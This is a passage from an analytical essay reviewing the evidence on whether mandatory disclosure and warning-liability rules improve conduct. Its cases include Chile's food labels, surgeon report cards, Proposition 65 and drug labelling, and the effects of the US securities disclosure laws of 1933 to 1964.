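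Real reductions could still make up most of the decline, but the national totals can't establish how much of it the inventory caused.

### Better recipes and healthier patients

A disclosure threshold can improve conduct when a firm has to change its product to get below it. Since June 2016, Chile has required black warning labels on packaged foods that exceed set limits for sugar, calories, salt or saturated fat. The state sets the wording, so a producer that wants to avoid the label has to change the recipe.

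Nano Barahona, Cristóbal Otero and Sebastián Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied the law's effects on breakfast cereals. Shoppers moved from labelled to unlabelled cereals, mostly when they had wrongly believed the labelled ones to be healthy. Producers reformulated many products, often to just below a limit. A cereal that goes from 24 to 22 grams of sugar per 100 grams gets under the original 22.5-gram limit with a modest but real reduction. Across packaged foods, Marcela Reyes and colleagues (2020) found that the share exceeding at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% after the law took effect.

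The same law also bans schools from selling labelled foods and restricts advertising them to children, so a producer could gain from reformulating even if parents ignored the label. But shoppers did switch between cereals, so the label probably mattered too.

A service is harder to grade when the provider can choose its customers. Phillip Leslie warned in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005) that health insurers might respond to report cards by pursuing the best grade even if the criteria were poor.

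Something similar had already happened in heart surgery. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients, of whom 1% will die after the operation, and 10 very sick ones, of whom 20% will die with surgery and 40% without it. If she operates on everyone, her expected death rate is 2.9%. If she turns away the sickest ten, it falls to 1%, but two more people are expected to die. The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, which reduces the incentive to turn away the sickest, but a surgeon may still know things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out.

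*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with those elsewhere. Because doctors can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack, the study also compared bypass patients with heart-attack patients generally. After the report cards came out, bypass patients became healthier relative to heart-attack patients, which suggests that doctors and hospitals were avoiding difficult cases. Patients also became better matched to hospitals. On balance, treatment cost more and outcomes were worse, especially for the sickest.

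The report cards changed conduct a good deal, even though they created little fear of liability for omissions. But surgeons could improve their figures faster by turning away sick patients than by getting better at surgery.

### Slavery statements with almost no sanction

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 gives companies much more freedom over what to disclose. Section 54 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. A director must sign it, and the company must link to it from its home page. But a company may comply by stating that it has taken no steps. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish a statement, but the Act sets no fine for failing to publish one. Private plaintiffs help enforce California's Proposition 65, a product-warning law, but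 have no comparable role under the Act.

In a 2019 independent review for the government, Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss cited an estimate that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all, and complained that some others treated the duty as a box-ticking exercise. In *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK* (2022), the Financial Reporting Council, the British accounting and governance regulator, examined 100 large listed companies. About one in ten had no statement, and only about a third of the statements it found were clear and easy to read.

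Large listed companies seem to comply more often than other companies, perhaps because investors and campaigners watch them. But compliance rates only measure whether companies publish statements, and a company can publish one every year without inspecting any suppliers. The figures are consistent with the view that a duty needs a sanction, but they don't show that a fine would have reduced forced labour. A fine for missing statements would probably produce more statements, many as vague as the existing ones.

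### The features that seem to matter

Restaurant grades and Chilean food labels are simple, and people see them when choosing what to buy. Inspectors also assign the restaurant grades. These features make it easier for customers to reward better products and harder for firms to attract them by changing only the wording. The grades and labels fit Fung, Graham and Weil's account of disclosure that becomes part of people's routines.

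Water reports fit this explanation less well. They are hard to read and go to people who can't change supplier, yet violations still seem to have fallen. Like the grades and labels, they rely on an outside standard for failure. A supplier has either exceeded the limit for a contaminant or it hasn't, and its managers usually have some way to stay below it. A slavery statement contains no comparable result. An outside standard therefore seems at least as important as giving people information when they are making a choice, although the water evidence is too fragile to establish this.

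The surgeons' case shows that an official measure isn't enough when the firm controls who or what is counted. Self-reporting creates a related problem for toxic releases, since a plant can report lower releases by changing how it estimates them, without changing its equipment.

Introducing restaurant grades in randomly chosen districts, and counting laboratory-confirmed illnesses as well as hospital admissions, would provide better evidence. Los Angeles averaged 1,701 confirmed salmonella cases a year between 1995 and 1999 but only 213 hospital admissions for it, so counting confirmed cases would give researchers much more data. The trial would still have to be large or run for years, because a single contaminated batch of eggs could otherwise distort the result.

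A study of water suppliers could have some prepare the annual report only for their own managers and others also send it to customers, with independent laboratories testing the water of both groups. If violations fell equally in both, preparing the report would explain the improvement. If they fell only where customers received the report, managers must have cared about what customers would think or do. To study toxic releases, researchers would need monitors at factory fences, including at plants that had dropped below the reporting threshold.

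## Do lawsuits over missing product warnings make products safer? Chemicals and medicines

Lawsuits over missing notices posed little risk to restaurants and water suppliers, but manufacturers face a much greater risk because American courts can treat a missing warning as a product defect. If liability for omissions improves conduct, the effect should appear in the products manufacturers sell.

### What a claimant must prove

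A manufacturer must warn of dangers it knows or should know about, unless they are obvious. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many state courts follow, a product is defective if a reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. An injured customer must prove that the warning was inadequate and that a better one would have prevented her injury.

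A customer who sues over a missing warning may find it hard to prove that the warning would have made a difference. Suppose a drain cleaner gives off poisonous gas when it meets bleach, and the label doesn't mention this. If the customer admits that she never reads labels, the manufacturer will argue that a warning would not have saved her. Some states help her by presuming that people obey warnings, much as courts in securities cases presume that investors relied on statements they never read. In states without that presumption, customers' failure to read labels makes warnings ineffective and also protects manufacturers that omit them.

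As in the earlier example, a manufacturer can usually avoid such suits by adding the warning instead of changing the product, unless the warning would drive away too many customers. Sometimes, though, it can't add the warning to the label.

Thousands of people with cancer sued Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, for failing to warn them about glyphosate, an ingredient in its weedkiller Roundup. Bayer could not easily add a cancer warning because the US Environmental Protection Agency had decided that glyphosate labels did not need one. In 2021 Bayer announced that it would replace glyphosate in its American lawn and garden products. It said the only reason was the risk of litigation. Some of the new versions contain diquat, a weedkiller that the European Union no longer approves, so the change may not have made the products safer.

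Pesticide makers now face less pressure from lawsuits over missing warnings. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, decided on June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that federal pesticide law bars these lawsuits when the EPA has approved a label without the warning (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The decision reversed a $1.25 million verdict (Targ, Leopold and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Dechert thinks the same reasoning could apply to over-the-counter medicines, cosmetics and some foods.

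### Proposition 65

Proposition 65, which California voters approved in 1986, makes it much easier to sue over a missing warning. The state's list of chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm had 879 entries in August 2026, according to *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics*. A business with at least ten employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before it knowingly exposes anyone to one of these chemicals. It can skip the warning if the exposure is low enough, but it has to prove this in court. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the chemical injured anyone, or that anyone would have read the warning.

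According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026), the Attorney General and some local prosecutors can enforce the law, and a private person can do so if none of them has taken up the case. A private enforcer must give 60 days' notice and certify that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the evidence. The penalty can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. The private enforcer keeps a quarter of it, and the defendant normally pays the enforcer's legal fees. One violation lasting 200 days could therefore cost a business up to $500,000 in penalties, of which the enforcer would keep $125,000.

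Most cases settle for far less. The California Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Business Issues Proposition 65* (2025), citing the Attorney General's data, reports more than 890 settlements in 2022, worth over $26 million, or about $29,000 each. The number rose to more than 1,300 in 2024. That year, about 40 private enforcers filed 5,398 notices of violation, up from 4,142 in 2023, according to the National Law Review. A business that omits a warning therefore runs a real risk of getting caught even if nobody falls ill.

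### Why businesses remove a chemical

Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed people at large manufacturers and retailers and found that California's Proposition 65 had led many companies to change their products, according to Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025). Food Packaging Forum's *California's Proposition 65 influences industry decision-making, research shows* reports that 81% of those interviewed said they used the state's list to avoid chemicals when buying from suppliers, and 69% used it to request information about ingredients. Some had dropped suppliers. Newser's *California Warning Labels Have Become a Joke. But They Work* reports that 63% had reformulated products sold outside California too. Megan Schwarzman, one of the researchers,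 said companies would rather eliminate a chemical than post a warning, and that eliminating it also avoids the threat of litigation.

Fear of lawsuits from private enforcers can't fully explain why companies reformulate products, because a proper warning label would cheaply remove most of that threat. Companies that pay for a new recipe instead must expect the warning to lose them money, probably because shoppers or retailers would avoid the product.

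The interviews are weak evidence of how common this is. They covered dozens of industries, but the companies were mostly top-earning brands and leading makers of green cleaning products, according to Scientific American. Executives have little reason to admit that their companies ignore cancer risks. Silent Spring Institute also disclosed in *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* that its funding has included payments that private enforcers directed to it in place of Proposition 65 penalties.

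Manufacturers removed the solvent trichloroethylene from most correction fluids and toluene from most nail polishes, and reduced the lead in ceramic glazes, according to *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, which draws on the state's Proposition 65 website. The Attorney General credits enforcement with reducing lead in products including infant formula and children's jewellery. Officials who run a law are not neutral judges of it, but these examples are easier to check than claims from an anonymous interview.

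### Looking for the effect in people's bodies

If businesses removed the chemicals, people should have less of them in their bodies. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) used blood and urine samples from a national health survey to study 37 chemicals between 1999 and 2016. It compared the change among Californians with the change elsewhere for chemicals that had samples from both before and after California listed them.

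California listed 11 of the chemicals during those years, and levels of six fell nationwide afterwards. But levels also fell for 11 of the 15 chemicals that the state had not listed by 2016. Three of the six (chloroform, toluene and the plastic softener DEHP) had been listed for another health effect before the survey began, so businesses already had to warn about them.

On average, the falls in California were not significantly different from those elsewhere. This result would be expected if the law did nothing, but also if it led companies to change their products nationwide. If the law cut exposure by 20% both in California and elsewhere, comparing the two would show no effect. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the law's influence is hard to isolate from that of federal and foreign rules, consumer campaigns and publicity about the chemicals.

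Their best evidence that listing mattered comes from chemicals that can replace each other. After California listed DEHP for reproductive harm in 2003, DEHP levels fell while levels of DiNP, a related softener, rose. California listed DiNP in December 2013, and the median level of its marker in urine fell by 65% between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 survey rounds. Other governments were also restricting this family of chemicals, so Proposition 65 may not fully account for these declines.

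The same pattern makes it doubtful how much safer people became. California listed bisphenol A (BPA), used in plastics and till receipts, in 2013. Its median level fell by 15% between the last two survey rounds, but the level of bisphenol S (BPS), an unlisted chemical that can replace it, rose by 20%. Businesses could be penalised over BPS only from the end of 2024, after it had been replacing BPA for more than a decade. In 2025 nearly a fifth of all notices concerned BPS, and two enforcers sued hundreds of companies, according to LexBlog's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026).

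### Warnings everywhere and suits for fees

A business usually pays no penalty for an unnecessary warning. Suppose 100 car parks each have a 5% chance that their air exceeds the limit for some listed chemical. An owner without a sign risks a $29,000 settlement, which is an expected cost of $1,450. If a sign costs $200 and doesn't drive customers away, all 100 owners will put one up, although only about five need to, and drivers won't be able to tell which car parks exceed the limit.

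A maker of baby shampoo expects parents to avoid a product with a cancer warning, but the owner of a parking garage doesn't expect a warning to drive away many customers. This may explain why companies remove chemicals from some products while warnings still appear "everywhere" on shelves and in garages, as Polsky and Schwarzman put it in an abstract reproduced by Public Citizen.

Most warnings also did not name the chemical before new rules took full effect in 2018, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026). Warnings on consumer products must now name at least one chemical, but they need not state the amount. A product slightly above the limit can therefore carry the same warning as one far above it, so a manufacturer that reduces the exposure but stays above the limit gains nothing from shoppers.

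Some warnings may mislead. In 2025 a federal court ruled that California could not require cancer warnings for acrylamide in food, because scientists disagree about the risk. LexBlog reports that the state appealed. In June 2026 California's Attorney General conceded that required cancer warnings for DEA, a chemical in some personal care products, violate the constitutional right to free speech, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026*.

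Critics say that many enforcers sue mainly for fees, and the Attorney General's objections to settlements give them some support. In 2024 he opposed a settlement with the tuna company Bumble Bee, arguing that it let mercury exposure rise without any warning. A court approved it anyway. In 2014 a judge approved fees that he had called apparently excessive in a tentative ruling. A reform that became law on September 27, 2026, requires a court to find that a settlement benefits the public (CalMatters, *AB 2577*, 2026). Courts will presume this if the business reduces the exposure or adds a missing warning, so a settlement can still consist of only a new warning and lawyers' fees.

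### Medicines

A drug company can't reformulate a medicine as easily as a nail polish, because the ingredient that treats the disease is often the one that causes the side effects. Lawsuits can do more to change how doctors use the drug than to change the drug itself. Most American states follow the learned intermediary rule, which lets the company warn the doctor instead of the patient. A patient who sues must usually prove that a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision. If the doctor testifies that she would have prescribed the drug the same way even with that warning, the claim normally fails.

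Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan and it entered an artery. The label mentioned this danger but lacked an instruction to use a drip rather than the riskier direct injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the drug's manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that it could not be liable because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label. The Supreme Court disagreed because FDA rules let a company strengthen a warning without waiting for approval. Wyeth could therefore be liable unless there was clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change.

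Six months later the FDA required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about tissue damage from injecting the drug. The agency may have acted for reasons other than the lawsuit, but Levine's case shows that a plaintiff can use a warning suit to demand safer use of a drug, not just a longer list of side effects.

*Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019) concerned patients whose thigh bones broke while they were taking the osteoporosis drug Fosamax. Merck said it had proposed a warning and the FDA had rejected it. The Supreme Court held that a company has a defence if it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a warning and the FDA replied that it would not approve the warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether this happened. A company is therefore safest if it proposes any warning it might later be sued for omitting.

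Jon Duke, Jeff Friedlin and Patrick Ryan (2011), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, examined 5,602 drug labels and found that they listed about 70 side effects on average. Duke thought fear of lawsuits explained much of this. The study doesn't establish that, because it didn't include a comparison group of labels written without the threat of a suit. Labels could also list so many side effects because the FDA requires companies to list them, and because doctors report more of them for drugs they prescribe often.

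A long label can still direct attention to the worst risks by putting them in a boxed warning. *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* identified 3,819 different reactions across 1,164 labels, but only 460 of them appeared in boxed warnings. About a third of the labels had a boxed warning.

### A warning that doctors noticed

In 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning on antidepressants after trials in children and adolescents found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those taking the drugs and 2% of those taking a placebo. In *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior after FDA Warnings and Media Coverage*, Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) used records from 11 American health plans to compare antidepressant use after the warnings with the earlier trend. In the second year, use was 31% below trend among adolescents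 and 14.5% below trend among adults over 29, whom the warning did not cover.

Lu and colleagues also found that poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by 22% among adolescents relative to the trend, which they took as a sign that suicide attempts had increased. Completed suicides did not change. Catherine Barber, Deborah Azrael and Matthew Miller replied in the *BMJ* that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, because many are not deliberate and most people who overdose deliberately take other drugs. They added that other national data showed no rise in attempts.

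The evidence that prescribing fell is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. But news coverage accompanied the warning, so doctors and parents may have responded to the headlines rather than the label. And because the FDA imposed the warning, the study shows how people react to a prominent warning, but not how lawsuits affect labels.

### Better products, worse warnings?

Liability may improve a product while making its warning less useful. For chemicals, there is fairly good evidence that the threat of lawsuits changes what companies sell, especially when they also expect buyers to dislike the warning. It is much less certain that people end up safer, because nobody has added up the harm from the substitutes. For medicines, there is little evidence on safety, and Levine's case is only one example.

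The claim about warnings is plausible but less well tested. Proposition 65 signs are too similar to help anyone compare two car parks, and the law's incentives explain why. It is harder to say that lawsuits have made drug labels less useful, since doctors may ignore the long list of risks and still read the boxed warning.

Proposition 65 exempts businesses with fewer than ten employees. Researchers could better test the law's effect on products by buying similar goods from businesses just below and just above that size and checking them for listed chemicals and likely substitutes. Both groups would have much the same shoppers, so cleaner products from the larger businesses would point to liability as the cause. Researchers would have to leave out small firms that supply big retailers, because those retailers may insist on compliance anyway.

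Researchers could use the Supreme Court's decision in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) to test whether liability lengthens drug labels. Makers of generic drugs must copy the brand-name label, so the Court held that patients can't sue them for failing to strengthen it. When the brand-name company leaves the market, the remaining manufacturers have little reason to fear a lawsuit over missing warnings. If their labels then grow more slowly than those of similar drugs whose brand-name maker stayed, liability probably lengthens labels. To test whether length affects doctors' decisions, researchers could randomly give doctors the full or a shortened label and ask them to choose a treatment for a patient at risk of a dangerous drug interaction.

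## What happened when securities disclosure became compulsory?

American securities law relies on both readers and liability. The Securities Act of 1933 made companies publish detailed information when they sold new shares or bonds to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made companies listed on stock exchanges report regularly. Daines and Jones note in *Truth or Consequences* (2012) that the Acts also introduced public and private means of enforcement, including a new federal agency, the SEC.

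Congress believed that adequate information would have kept investors from buying about $25 billion of worthless securities. In his 2015 book *Wasting a Crisis*, Mahoney calls the idea that disclosure was inadequate before the Acts "demonstrably wrong", according to *In Defense of a Federally Mandated Disclosure System*, which disagrees with him. A 2014 article in *Regulation*, the Cato Institute's magazine, pointed out that after eight decades there was still no definitive answer to whether the laws worked.

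### New issues before and after 1933

The economist George Stigler started the dispute with *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964). He compared how new shares sold in the 1920s and new shares sold after the Second World War performed against the market in the years after their sale. According to Mahoney's summary, Stigler concluded that the laws had not affected buyers' returns. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied the same year that returns varied less after 1933.

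The reply matters because average returns are a poor test of whether investors are better informed. Suppose ten companies sell shares, and five will prove to be worth $15 a share and five $5. Investors who can't tell them apart pay $10 for each share, then gain 50% on half of them and lose 50% on the rest. If disclosure shows which companies are which, investors pay $15 for the good shares and $5 for the bad ones, and break even on both. The average return is zero either way, but the spread of returns falls from plus or minus 50% to nothing, and the better companies raise more money. The average would improve only if investors had previously been too optimistic about new issues as a group.

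But the spread of returns also falls if risky companies stop selling shares. A law that drove away every new mining venture and left only electricity companies would make returns more uniform, even if investors knew no more than before. Stigler suspected that the law had mostly kept new companies out of the market.

Later studies did not solve this problem. Gregg Jarrell (1981) compared issues from shortly before and shortly after the SEC's creation, and also found no improvement in average returns, though the later issues were less risky. Carol Simon (1989) separated shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) from those traded elsewhere, and new companies from established ones. Average returns improved only for new companies off the NYSE, whose shares investors had been overpricing. The spread of returns narrowed more generally. Her results suggest that the law helped most where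 investors had lacked reliable information, but the departure of riskier companies could still explain part of the narrower spread.

Before 1933, other rules already required most of the items that the Act listed, so none of these comparisons is between compulsory disclosure and a market without disclosure rules. A finding that little changed could mean either that disclosure rules have no effect or that the earlier rules had already produced most of the effect.

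### Companies that already disclosed

George Benston tested the effects of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973). He compared listed companies that had published their sales figures voluntarily with those that did so only when the law required it. He found no sign that compulsory reports had benefited investors in the second group. Irwin Friend and Randolph Westerfield disputed his analysis.

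Benston's design also misses any benefit that both groups shared. A company that had always published its sales now faced new penalties for publishing false figures. If those penalties made every company's figures more trustworthy, the difference between the groups would still be zero. His result is therefore evidence against the value of the extra sales figures, but it hardly tests the effect of the new liability.

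Mahoney and Mei (2006), in *Mandatory vs. contractual disclosure in securities markets*, asked whether the documents that NYSE companies filed between 1933 and 1935 contained new information for investors. These companies already had to meet the exchange's own disclosure rules. Mahoney and Mei looked for changes in trading volume, volatility and the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a dealer will buy and sell a share. Dealers tend to widen this gap when they fear trading with somebody better informed. The filings had almost no detectable effect.

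Another version of the study found unusually heavy trading and large price movements around earnings announcements, but not around companies' first filings under the 1934 Act. The response to earnings is evidence against the possibility that investors in the 1930s reacted too slowly for such tests to detect. The new information in the first filings was mainly about managers' pay and who owned the company, and Mahoney and Mei infer that it did not affect what the shares were worth.

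This is good evidence that the first filings contained little news about the largest companies, but weaker evidence that the duty to disclose was useless. If managers restrain their pay because they will have to report it, investors can anticipate the benefit as soon as they expect the law to pass, so the share price need not change when the filing arrives.

### The companies that Congress missed

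The Acts of the 1930s left a large gap. Many companies' shares traded over the counter, through dealers instead of on an exchange, and their duties depended on their history. Listed companies had to do four things:

- register with the SEC
- file regular financial reports
- send shareholders a proxy statement before votes, with details of directors and their pay
- report share holdings and trades by insiders

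An over-the-counter company had to register and file reports if it had made a substantial public offering since 1936. Otherwise it had none of the four duties, however large it was.

Investors in these companies often knew very little. The SEC studied a random sample of over-the-counter companies in 1962. More than a quarter published no financial reports that year, and 95% of requests for shareholders' votes in board elections left out managers' pay. In August 1964 Congress extended all four duties to over-the-counter companies with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders. The minimum number of shareholders later fell to 500.

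Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen studied this change in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2005). No electronic price records existed for these shares, so they compiled their own from four years of weekly listings in the financial newspaper *Barron's*. They sorted 1,196 companies by size and by whether they were already filing reports at the start of 1963, before anyone had seriously discussed the law. They didn't sort companies by whether they later complied because that would have favoured those that had grown.

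| Over-the-counter companies | Duties before | Expected duties after | Number | Return above the risk-free rate, January 1963 to November 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, not filing | 0 | 4 | 240 | 55.9% |
| Large, already filing | 2 | 4 | 738 | 43.8% |
| Small, not filing | 0 | 0 | 124 | 38.0% |
| Small, already filing | 2 | 2 | 94 | 31.7% |

The companies that faced the biggest change did best. But smaller companies may do worse for many reasons, so Greenstone and colleagues also compared each group with listed companies of similar size and ratio of book value to market value, whose duties did not change. Compared with these companies, shares in the large companies that had not been filing earned an extra 11.5% to 22.1% between the law's proposal and its entry into force, depending on the method. Most of the gain came while Congress was still debating the law.

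That estimate depends on a standard adjustment for market movements, company size, book value relative to price, and recent price trends, all of which affect share returns. The unadjusted extra return was only 7.8%, which could easily be chance. Three of the five adjusted estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level. Large companies that were already filing gained between 1.9% and 8.4%, but none of those estimates was clearly different from zero.

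Two checks make the larger estimate more believable. Over the next 58 weeks, when there was almost no further news about the law, no group did unusually well or badly. Between 1962 and 1966, profits also grew faster at the large companies that had not been filing than at listed companies, and the difference equaled 3% to 4% of their original market value. But some of that growth may have come before the law.

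### When a company came under the law

Companies had different deadlines because their financial years ended at different times. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) explain that the different deadlines gave the researchers a second test, since an event that moved the whole over-the-counter market could not have caused gains that followed each company's own timetable.

The SEC waited 60 days after receiving a company's papers to announce that the company had complied, and the news could leak at any time before then. Greenstone and colleagues therefore measured returns over ten weeks, from eight weeks before the week of the announcement to one week after it. The complying companies' shares rose about 3.5% more than those of similar listed companies. Their returns had not been unusual in the weeks before this period, and the gains did not reverse in the weeks after it. This result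 hardly changes with the statistical adjustment.

The 3.5% doesn't measure the full value of disclosure, because traders already expected many companies to comply. If coming under the law adds 10% to a company's value and traders think there is a 65% chance that it will comply, the price already includes 6.5 points of that gain, so confirmation adds only the other 3.5.

Oddly, shares in companies already filing financial reports rose by the same 3.5%, though these companies only had to add proxy statements and reports on insiders. Roughly two-thirds of each group complied during this period, so traders probably had similar expectations of both. Investors may have cared more about the rules on insiders than about financial reports. But that is hard to reconcile with the much weaker gains for existing filers over the whole period, and neither set of results is enough to establish which requirements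 mattered more to investors.

Allen Ferrell had studied the same law in 2004 and found little difference between the returns of over-the-counter and listed companies. But he did not separate companies by whether they were already filing. About three-quarters of the companies in the *Barron's* tables he used were probably already filing, according to Greenstone and colleagues, so his average may have hidden a gain among the rest. His comparison also stopped at the start of 1965, before many companies had filed for the first time.

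### Whose gain, and from what

Greenstone and colleagues conclude that compulsory disclosure can make managers focus more on share value. They estimate that shareholders in the most affected companies gained between $3.2 billion and $6.2 billion in 2005 dollars. Some of that gain may have come at the expense of insiders.

A rise in a company's share price can't show whether a disclosure law created wealth or only transferred it from managers to shareholders. Suppose outside investors own all of a company's shares, and its managers spend $10 million of its money on an office that is worth only $4 million to them. If disclosure stops this, the shareholders gain $10 million and the managers lose $4 million, so the two groups together are $6 million better off. If the managers had been paying themselves the $10 million in cash, they would lose the same amount that the shareholders gain. The share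 price rises equally in both cases.

Share prices can't separate the effect of information from that of liability either, because the companies became subject to both at once. Before the 1964 amendments, state courts generally did not let shareholders sue an accountant over carelessly prepared accounts unless they had dealt with him directly. The amendments brought the companies under federal law and the SEC. They also let a company recover any profit that an insider made by buying and selling its shares within six months, even if every report about the trades was accurate.

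There is some reason to think penalties were important. The publisher Moody's already printed financial data on nearly all the large over-the-counter companies, whether or not they filed with the SEC. If investors lacked only facts, filing should have made little difference. Yet before the law, companies that filed had bid-ask spreads about one percentage point narrower than those that didn't, after adjusting for share price. Greenstone and colleagues suggest that insiders at companies that didn't file may not have faced adequate penalties for giving the market false information. If so, the law helped investors believe facts they already had. But companies that filed also published more and may have differed in other ways, so their narrower spreads don't prove that penalties made the difference.

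The results may not apply to all companies. Many of the companies that had avoided the rules seem to have been large enough to list on an exchange, and their managers may have had more to hide than most. If those managers were unusually self-serving, exposing them would make the law look more valuable than it would be for companies in general.

### Companies that left the market

Companies can also avoid a disclosure law by leaving the market where it applies. In *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (2005), Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz studied a 1999 rule that required companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market for small companies' shares, to file reports with the SEC or be removed. About three-quarters of the companies that had not been filing left, mostly for a less regulated market, and their shares became harder to trade.

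A reporting bill of $100,000 takes only 1 percent of the profit of a company that earns $10 million a year, but half the profit of one that earns $200,000. Small companies may therefore have left because reporting was too expensive, not because they had something to hide. In 1964 the president of the American Stock Exchange estimated the annual cost for most newly covered companies at only $1,500 to $3,000, which may be one reason so many of them complied.

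The rule raised the share prices of Bulletin Board companies that were already filing and made their shares easier to trade, though their own duties had not changed. This fits Easterbrook and Fischel's argument that one company's disclosure helps investors judge others, but the filing companies may also have benefited because firms of doubtful quality had left the Board. In either case, a study that looked only at companies still on the Bulletin Board would have made the rule seem better than it was.

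### Facts that investors could already find

The mine-safety rule discussed earlier comes closer to separating the effect of informing readers from the effect of creating liability, because the facts were already public. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the study, again reports that labour productivity fell slightly along with citations and injuries.

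The small fall in productivity is evidence that miners were working more carefully, although it could have other causes. If owners had merely argued more with inspectors or hidden injuries, miners would have had no reason to produce less.

Either channel could explain the result, since owners had to worry about both new readers and a new certification. But the result does rule out the idea that a disclosure law can work only by revealing something secret. It also shows a benefit that the studies of share returns could not, because they measured only shareholders' gains, and a safer mine mainly benefits its workers.

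### Revision before the sale

All these studies treat disclosure as something a company writes and investors then read. In *The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure*, Platt (2024) argues that the early system was effective because government staff read the documents first and made companies rewrite them, a step these studies leave out.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company could start selling securities 20 days after filing a registration statement unless the Federal Trade Commission had begun formal proceedings to stop it. Congress expected officials to check only briefly for obvious faults. When the law took effect in July 1933, companies filed dozens of statements at once, and by some accounts more than 100. The Commission, which ran the system until the SEC took over the following year, had about a dozen employees to read them. They found every statement seriously deficient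 and recommended proceedings against all the companies.

Their director, Baldwin Bane, had them write letters instead. Each letter listed the faults and invited the company to correct them, with an implied threat of proceedings if it refused. To get round the deadline, Bane told companies to file a trivial amendment, which restarted the 20-day period. Once staff were satisfied, they could let the sale go ahead early. Only months earlier, Congress had refused to give the agency that power, but in 1940 it changed the law to match the practice.

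These letters soon became routine. Between 1946 and 1951, companies received them for more than 96% of the registration statements that took effect. Some companies withdrew their offerings when they learned what they would have to disclose. By 1936, they had withdrawn offerings worth about $300 million, more than three times the value that the agency had blocked through formal orders. Between 1955 and 1971, companies filed 32,312 statements and withdrew 546 after receiving letters, while the SEC issued only 66 stop orders.

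This is a third mechanism, separate from both readers and lawsuits. The official who demands a change doesn't have to buy or sell anything, and nobody has to lose money first. She resembles a gatekeeper, except that she doesn't depend on the company for fees or owe investors damages if she misses something. Her main advantage is time, because a company that needs to raise money while share prices are high may prefer adding an awkward paragraph to spending another month arguing about it.

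The letters may also help explain why returns on new issues varied less once disclosure became compulsory. If weak companies withdrew after reading the SEC's objections, their shares never entered Jarrell's or Simon's figures. Some of the drop in variation would then have come from officials discouraging the worst offerings, rather than from investors judging new issues better.

Platt makes a strong case that the letters replaced the system Congress had designed. His claim that they made disclosure work is less certain, because it relies mostly on what officials and lawyers thought at the time. James Landis, who helped draft the Act, doubted that it would have survived without Bane. There was no similar group of companies whose documents went unread, so nobody can measure how much the letters improved the documents that were read. The letters also caused delays, which by 1960 had often stretched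 the 20 days to between 40 and 60.

The letters could not have worked on their own. Platt acknowledges that the duty to register and the formal sanctions were necessary, since a company could otherwise have ignored the agency. An official can also learn only so much from a document. In 1933 William O. Douglas and George Bates warned that the agency would never know thousands of companies well enough to judge whether their detailed statements were true. For example, an examiner can ask why a mining company doesn't mention its dam but can't tell from the reply whether the dam is safe.

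### The value of the whole package

There is fairly strong evidence from 1964 that compulsory disclosure can benefit outside shareholders when it is enforced and applies to large companies that previously had few duties. The evidence from the 1930s is weaker, but it mostly concerns companies that other rules already covered. The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because a new duty should achieve more at a company that had told its shareholders almost nothing than at one the NYSE had supervised for years.

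The gains cannot be credited to the published documents alone. The companies covered in 1964 also faced restrictions on insiders, new legal risks and an agency that read their reports, and no study has measured how much each contributed. A legislature that copied the disclosure requirements but left out the penalties and the staff could not count on the same results.

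## Does securities disclosure change when liability rises or falls?

The companies that came under American disclosure law in 1964 became subject to new duties and new penalties at the same time. To isolate the effect of the penalties, researchers need cases in which the threat of sanction varied more than the required disclosures. They have looked for such cases by comparing countries and by following American companies after Congress, a court or a state legislature made it harder for investors to sue.

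### Scoring the laws of 49 countries

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, asked a lawyer in each of 49 countries to describe the rules in force in December 2000 for selling new shares to the public. They turned the answers into three scores between 0 and 1.

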